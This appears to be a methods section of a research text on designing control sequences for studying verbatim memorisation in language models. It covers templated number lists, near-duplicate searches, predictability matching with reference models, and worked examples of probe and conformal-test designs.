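Researchers can sort any sequence by whether it was in the training data, whether the model reproduces it, and whether it is predictable. A sequence is predictable if a rule visible in the prefix determines the suffix, even if a particular model gets the suffix wrong.

| In training? | Reproduced? | Predictable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The numbers from 181 to 202 |
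| Yes | Yes | No | Paul's list of sinners |
| Yes | No | Yes | A counting list that passes 28999, where the model gets the next number wrong |
| Yes | No | No | A news article that the model saw once |
| No | Yes | Yes | A newly made list, "47-23, 47-24, 47-25" and so on (a predictable control) |
| No | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| No | No | Yes | A newly made list in which the model makes a counting error |
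| No | No | No | A news article from after the training cutoff |

A model cannot work out an unpredictable suffix that it never saw. If a model seems to have done so, the search most likely missed a near-duplicate. The model may also have learned the facts from text with different wording, as it probably did with the list of presidents that Liu and colleagues found.

This nearly empty category is the main obstacle to a clean experiment. The ideal control for Paul's list of sinners would be equally unpredictable and equally well reproduced, but absent from the training data. Since such passages hardly exist, researchers have to combine several imperfect comparisons:

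| Comparison | What both have in common | What a difference could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Paul's list and a news article seen once | In training, unpredictable | Storage, the number of copies, or the model's certainty |
| Paul's list and a new number list | Reproduced | Storage, or the difference between prose and lists |
| An old number list and a new one | Reproduced, predictable | Training on that particular list |
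| A new list that the model completes and one that it doesn't | Not in training, predictable | Success at continuing a pattern |
| A news article seen once and a new article | Not reproduced, unpredictable | Training that did not lead to reproduction |

Most studies compare reproduced passages with training text that the model fails to reproduce. If a probe responds to Paul's list but not to the news article, it may be detecting certainty. If it also doesn't respond to new number lists, certainty alone can't explain the response. Comparing an old number list with a new one has the fewest confounds of the five comparisons, but it only covers text that the model could have produced without memorising it.

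Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two models on the same passage, one that saw it in training and one that didn't. If they have only a single finished model, they have to build control sequences themselves.

### From a memorised template to a control

A practical starting point is a template that the model reproduces, such as the list from "28-63" to "28-78". The recipe has four steps:

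1. Change the start value, the step, the separator or the wording.
2. Search the training data for exact and near matches, and discard any list that has one.
3. Give the model the first 32 tokens and keep the lists that it completes exactly under greedy decoding.
4. Match the remaining lists to the memorised sequences in length, domain, token rarity and token-by-token predictability.

The possible changes affect the task in different ways:

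| Change | New list | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Start value | 47-23, 47-24, 47-25 | The same copying and counting with other numbers |
| Step | 28-23, 28-26, 28-29 | The model has to find the difference and add it |
| Separator | 28/23; 28/24; 28/25 | The same counting, but the tokeniser may split the text differently |
| Wording | Lot 28-23, Lot 28-24 | More fixed text to copy, and fewer numbers in the 64 tokens |

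Changing the start value usually gives the closest control, but the new value should keep the carries in the same positions. The original list goes from 69 to 70 in the prefix, and its suffix runs from 71 to 78 without a change in the tens. A list that starts at 47-23 has the same layout, because it goes from 29 to 30 in the prefix and its suffix runs from 31 to 38. If it started at 47-27, the step from 39 to 40 would fall in the suffix and could make the list harder.

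The start value also has to move far enough to limit overlap with the original list. A list from 28-64 to 28-79 shares all but one of its entries with the original, so a model could complete most of it from a stored copy.

For the search, researchers must decide how different a list has to be to count as new. Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token suffix when they measured near-verbatim reproduction of books. In the example, replacing 28 with 47 changes 8 of the 32 suffix tokens, and replacing the second number in each entry changes another 8. With a tolerance of five edits, either change alone makes the list a non-member. With a tolerance of ten, both changes are necessary. No tolerance is obviously correct. Cooper and colleagues explain that researchers tend to use simple distance measures with low tolerances, partly because it is hard to design a measure of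 similar meaning that doesn't confuse memorisation with generalisation.

Short overlaps with older text can't be used to identify contaminated controls. Cooper and colleagues point out that at a length of one or two tokens, nearly every continuation probably appears somewhere in older text, so a filter would remove all the controls. Counting lists have this problem at greater lengths too, because they share many short runs of numbers and separators.

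A second search should ignore formatting, because "181 182 183" is hardly new if the corpus contains "181, 182, 183". The Pile probably contains nearly every series of consecutive three-digit numbers, so the plainest lists may have no strict non-members of the same kind. Researchers then have to use less common forms, such as two-part labels, but a list resembles the template it is supposed to stand in for less as its form becomes more unusual.

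In the third step, researchers should keep the failures as a separate group and report their number. A recipe that yields 190 exact completions from 200 lists produces typical controls, while one that yields 10 selects the few lists the model happened to complete. Researchers should also rerun the memorised sequences on the same hardware and software, since some sequences on the published list failed when Eichin and colleagues retested them.

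### Matching predictability without matching storage

Length is easy to match because every sample has 64 tokens. To match the domain, controls for a list of addresses from source code need to look like source code, and controls for a list of page numbers need to look like an index. Token rarity matters because a number such as 2000 is far more common than 8347, even if both are single tokens.

Researchers can't match non-member controls to memorised sequences on duplicate count, because a non-member by definition has no copies in the training data and a memorised sequence has at least one. They can compare how often the general format occurs, such as how many two-part lists with hyphens and commas the corpus contains, but this is a different quantity. To study the effect of duplicates, they need controls from the training data with similar counts, and they can then no longer guarantee that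 the model never saw the text.

Predictability can be matched, but not with the tested model's own perplexity, since memorising a passage lowers it. These invented values show the problem:

| Suffix | Perplexity for the tested model | Perplexity for a model that never saw the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Paul's list of sinners | 1.05 | 9.00 |
| Old number list | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| New number list | 1.06 | 1.08 |

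The new number list matches the Bible passage very well on the tested model's perplexity. Perplexity under the other model shows that only the number list was easy to guess. Matching on the tested model's perplexity would therefore treat an effect of memorisation as a property of the text.

The reference model must not have seen the candidate or a near-duplicate of it. Researchers could use a Pythia checkpoint from before the first exposure, but an early checkpoint may still be bad at counting and so underestimate how predictable a list is. A smaller model from the same family is unsuitable because it trained on the same text. A model trained on another corpus may have seen the same Bible passages and licences. Retraining without the candidate is the safest choice, but it takes the most compute.

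An average over the suffix is not enough either. Take two suffixes of four tokens and their losses under the reference model, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Suffix B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both have a perplexity of about 2.7. In suffix A, the last token has a probability of only 2.5%, so greedy decoding will almost certainly fail there. In suffix B, each token has a probability of 37% and may well be the first choice every time. A simple measure of the mismatch is the average difference at each position:

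distance(A, B) = (1/ℓ) × Σᵢ |lossᵢ(A) − lossᵢ(B)|

Here ℓ is the number of tokens. The distance between the two suffixes is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 2.7) / 4 = 1.35, even though their averages are equal. For templates, matching on this distance also pairs lists whose hard tokens fall in the same places, such as the second number of each entry.

A new passage can fully match a memorised one only if the text is easy to guess. If the new passage is as unpredictable to the reference model as Paul's list of sinners, the tested model will reproduce the list but fail to complete the new passage.

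### Worked example: a probe that flags new number lists

The following figures are illustrative. A team trains a probe to distinguish passages that Pythia has memorised from ordinary training passages that it fails to reproduce. They then test it on four groups of sequences that were not used to train it:

| Test group | Sequences | Flagged as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised passages | 1,000 | 950 (95%) |
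| Ordinary passages, not reproduced | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| New number lists that Pythia completes | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| New number lists where Pythia makes an error | 200 | 30 (15%) |

With the usual controls, the probe is 95% accurate, but it also flags as memorised 90% of the lists that Pythia completes without having seen them. On an equal mix of memorised passages and these lists, its accuracy would be (95% + 10%) / 2 = 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

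The lists with errors help explain why, because the probe flags few of them. It therefore seems to detect that Pythia is continuing the text successfully. If it had flagged most of these lists too, it might have been reacting only to digits, or behaving erratically on text unlike its training data.

This conclusion depends on a thorough search for near-duplicates. If the search missed copies of many of the 180 flagged lists in the training data, the probe might have flagged those lists correctly and could be better than it appears.

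The team could retrain the probe with new number lists among the non-memorised examples. The probe might then learn to classify any text with digits as non-memorised, which would give excellent results on further lists. To prevent this, the memorised examples should include text with digits, such as the passage that assigns 12,000 people to each tribe of Israel. The final test should use a kind of predictable text that was absent from the probe's training, such as repeated phrases.

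Researchers can use the same groups when they switch off parts of a network. If the model stops reproducing the memorised passages but still completes the new lists, the damage is at least partly specific to memorised text. If it fails at both, the researchers may have disabled something that any exact continuation needs.

### Worked example: a threshold that no number list can pass

In the conformal test, predictable controls set the score that a candidate must exceed. In a hypothetical case, researchers want to know whether a model memorised the list from 181 to 202. They make 99 new lists in a similar format and score each by the probability that the model generates its suffix. The candidate scores 0.97, and 40 of the controls score at least as high.

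| Accepted false-positive rate | Control that sets the threshold | Threshold | Result for a score of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Highest | 0.996 | No claim |
| 5% | Fifth highest | 0.990 | No claim |

The p-value is (1 + 40) / 100 = 0.41. To exceed 0.996, the model would have to give the 32 suffix tokens an average probability of about 99.99%. Even a model that had stored the list perfectly might fall short, and a model that counts well could come just as close.

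Greedy decoding makes a claim impossible because it scores every completed sequence 1 and every other sequence 0. If the model completes the candidate and 90 of the 99 controls, the candidate ties with those 90, and its p-value is (1 + 90) / 100 = 0.91. The candidate cannot pass by tying with these controls, and it cannot score higher than 1.

With ordinary prose as controls, the same list would pass easily, but this would show only that it is easier to continue than prose.

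The high threshold is not a fault in the test, because the model's score on a perfectly regular list cannot show whether it stored the list. The test can detect memorisation when the list has an irregularity. Suppose the original list left out 28-74, and the researchers make 99 new lists with one entry missing from each suffix. The model predicts that each series will continue, so it might give the correct gap a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the highest control score is 0.004 and the original list scores 0.9, the p-value is 1/100, and the researchers can claim memorisation at the 1% level. The result would show that the model learned something specific to this list, although it may have stored only the gap.

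The third step of the recipe depends on how the controls will be used. For a probe, researchers can keep only the lists that the model completes. For the conformal test, they must select the controls by the same rule as the candidates. If they chose the candidate without checking whether the model could complete it, they must also keep the lists it failed to complete, or the threshold will be too high. If the candidate comes from the published list of sequences that Pythia reproduces, the controls should pass the same completion test.

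### How existing designs compare

Eichin and colleagues used two control groups, one with at most 5 duplicates per passage to match the recollected passages, and one with more than 5 to match the recited passages. (An appendix gives "at most 5" for both, presumably by mistake.) All the control passages come from the training data, and the final model reproduces none of them.

This design is good for studying repetition because it compares memorised and non-memorised passages from the same side of the duplicate threshold, but it does not control for predictability. The researchers reduced this problem by filtering out samples with more than five digits, repeated strings, certain code characters or too many capitals. The filter excludes number lists from all groups, since even "181 182" has six digits. However, it cannot remove stock phrases or other predictable prose from the memorised groups.

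The controls also come from the end of the training data, which Eichin and colleagues say only the last checkpoint was trained on. An intermediate checkpoint may therefore have been trained on some of the memorised passages but none of the controls, so part of the difference between the two could come from exposure alone.

Eichin and colleagues set selected parameters to zero, then measured how much the loss on the controls rose and how many of the tokens generated for them changed. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random parameters. These are sensible checks for general damage, but they can't show whether the model lost the ability to continue predictable text for 32 tokens, because it completed none of the controls before any parameters were removed. Adding a group of non-members that the model does complete would fill this gap.

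In *ROTE*, Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences of letters. Each sequence repeats a random seed string, and the researchers set how compressible this seed is. They measured its complexity as the number of codes that Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression (LZW) needs to encode it. LZW reads a string from left to right and builds a dictionary of phrases. Whenever the next letter would make a phrase that isn't in the dictionary, LZW outputs a code for the current phrase and adds the new one. "ABAC" needs four codes for four letters, while "ABABABA" needs four for seven, because LZW can reuse "AB" and "ABA".

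The seed generator starts with all the chosen letters in random order and adds random letters until the complexity reaches the target. The researchers kept only seeds whose complexity matched the target exactly. They extended each seed to 3,500 symbols, withheld the last 100, and tested whether the trained model could generate those symbols from the 100 before them.

They also calculated how much context is needed to determine the next symbol. The ambiguity rate is the share of positions in the seed where the last r symbols could precede more than one symbol. In "ABACABAC…", A can precede B or C, so the rate for one symbol of context is 50%. With two symbols it is zero, because "BA" always precedes C and "CA" always precedes B. For every seed, 18 or fewer symbols of context were enough.

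This measure assumes that the model already knows the seed. Someone who sees only "BA" has no reason to expect C. To continue a pattern without having stored it, a model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current context in the prompt. In ROTE, this depends on the length of the seed:

| LZW complexity | Length of the seeds | Can the model copy from the 100-symbol context? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–18 | Yes, the context contains several repetitions |
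| 30 | 33–82 | Yes |
| 50 | 65–171 | Only for the shorter seeds |
| 70 | 97–263 | Hardly ever |
| 90 | 127–365 | No, the context is shorter than one repetition |

At a complexity of 90, a model that generates all 100 symbols correctly must have stored information about the seed in its weights. In a smaller experiment at this level, with models of about 200,000 parameters, four of the six architectures did so in all eight runs. At a complexity of 10, copying would be enough, but the model may have stored the seed anyway because it had trained on many repetitions of the seed. The withheld symbols are therefore not strictly non-members. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari describe the task as reproducing a known pattern, and warn against applying the results to natural language or large-scale training.

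Complexity does not fully determine difficulty. The average error in the generated symbols, measured as a normalised edit distance, rose from 0.003 at a complexity of 10 to 0.099 at 70, but fell at 90. The researchers suggest that the number of letters and the length of context needed also matter. Like zlib, LZW overestimates the complexity of sequences of increasing numbers.

ROTE's generator could still produce controls for a model that is already trained, such as Pythia. Researchers could fill the 32-token prefix by repeating a new random seed of a dozen letters, then test whether the model continues the pattern. Such a seed is very unlikely to occur in any corpus, and varying its complexity would make the task easier or harder. The results would apply to copying but not to counting.

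Another approach is to create the groups before training. For *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, randomly chose 50 questions from each of five benchmarks, added them with their answers to the training data, and held back the other 950. Random selection makes the two groups equally predictable on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. The researchers then trained otherwise identical models with different settings of a parameter a:

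loss = (1 − a) × ordinary loss + a × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss is computed from probabilities that exaggerate the model's preferences, and it pushes the model harder to assign high probability to its training text. As *a* increased, accuracy on the added questions improved for all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the other questions stayed roughly the same.

These were benchmark questions, not 32-token suffixes, and the model saw the added ones several times. But the design would work for templates. Researchers could make 200 number lists, add a random half to the training data and compare the two halves afterwards. They could also choose the number of copies, which they can't match when they look for controls after training.

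Experiments that delete text and retrain, such as the one in *Train Once, Answer All*, also produce possible controls, because any deleted sequence that the new model still completes meets the condition of exact reproduction. These sequences may still be members, since many of the texts that OLMo 2 1B had completed were licences and other boilerplate, which tend to have near-duplicates. The alphabet and the ten times table, which survived the five-token filter in Liu and colleagues' experiment, are better candidates.

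### Predictable prose and the cost of strict matching

Number lists cannot replace predictable prose as controls. A model continues a list by copying and counting, but it completes "Thank you for your time and" because it has learned a common phrase. A probe that doesn't flag number lists may still flag stock phrases, and an experiment that leaves counting intact may still damage ordinary fluency.

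Prose controls are hard to find at the usual suffix length of 50 tokens, because models hardly ever complete that much new prose exactly, as the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues showed. Researchers can use shorter suffixes, but then they must also shorten those in the memorised group, which makes it harder to tell memorisation from guessing.

Repeating new prose also makes it predictable. When Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat new passages from its prompt, it did so exactly in 70.6% of cases. For a model without instruction tuning, the prompt could contain a new sentence followed by the start of its repetition. Such controls have the vocabulary and grammar of prose, and the model reproduces them without having stored them. But it does so by copying, so they test a different kind of predictability than stock phrases do.

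Some texts have no close controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new ones. Researchers can use other unseen mysteries instead, as long as they say that the match is loose. The list from 181 to 202 also lacks a close control if every plain list of three-digit numbers is already in the corpus.

Matching can also be too strict. If researchers keep only memorised passages that have an equally predictable non-member passage, they discard Paul's list of sinners and keep the templates, which are the passages it is least clear the model stored. A probe that detects stored text well might then appear to detect nothing.

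Matching controls on the tested model's certainty also removes part of the effect researchers want to measure, because storage makes a model certain. Researchers can't assume that mechanisms used for both memorised and predictable text are irrelevant to recitation. Huang, Yang and Potts found that models use general language abilities to produce memorised passages. An attention head that helps with both a new number list and a stored verse may be necessary for reciting the verse, even though it stores none of it. Subtracting everything the two have in common would leave only what is specific to stored text, which may be too little to produce the passage.
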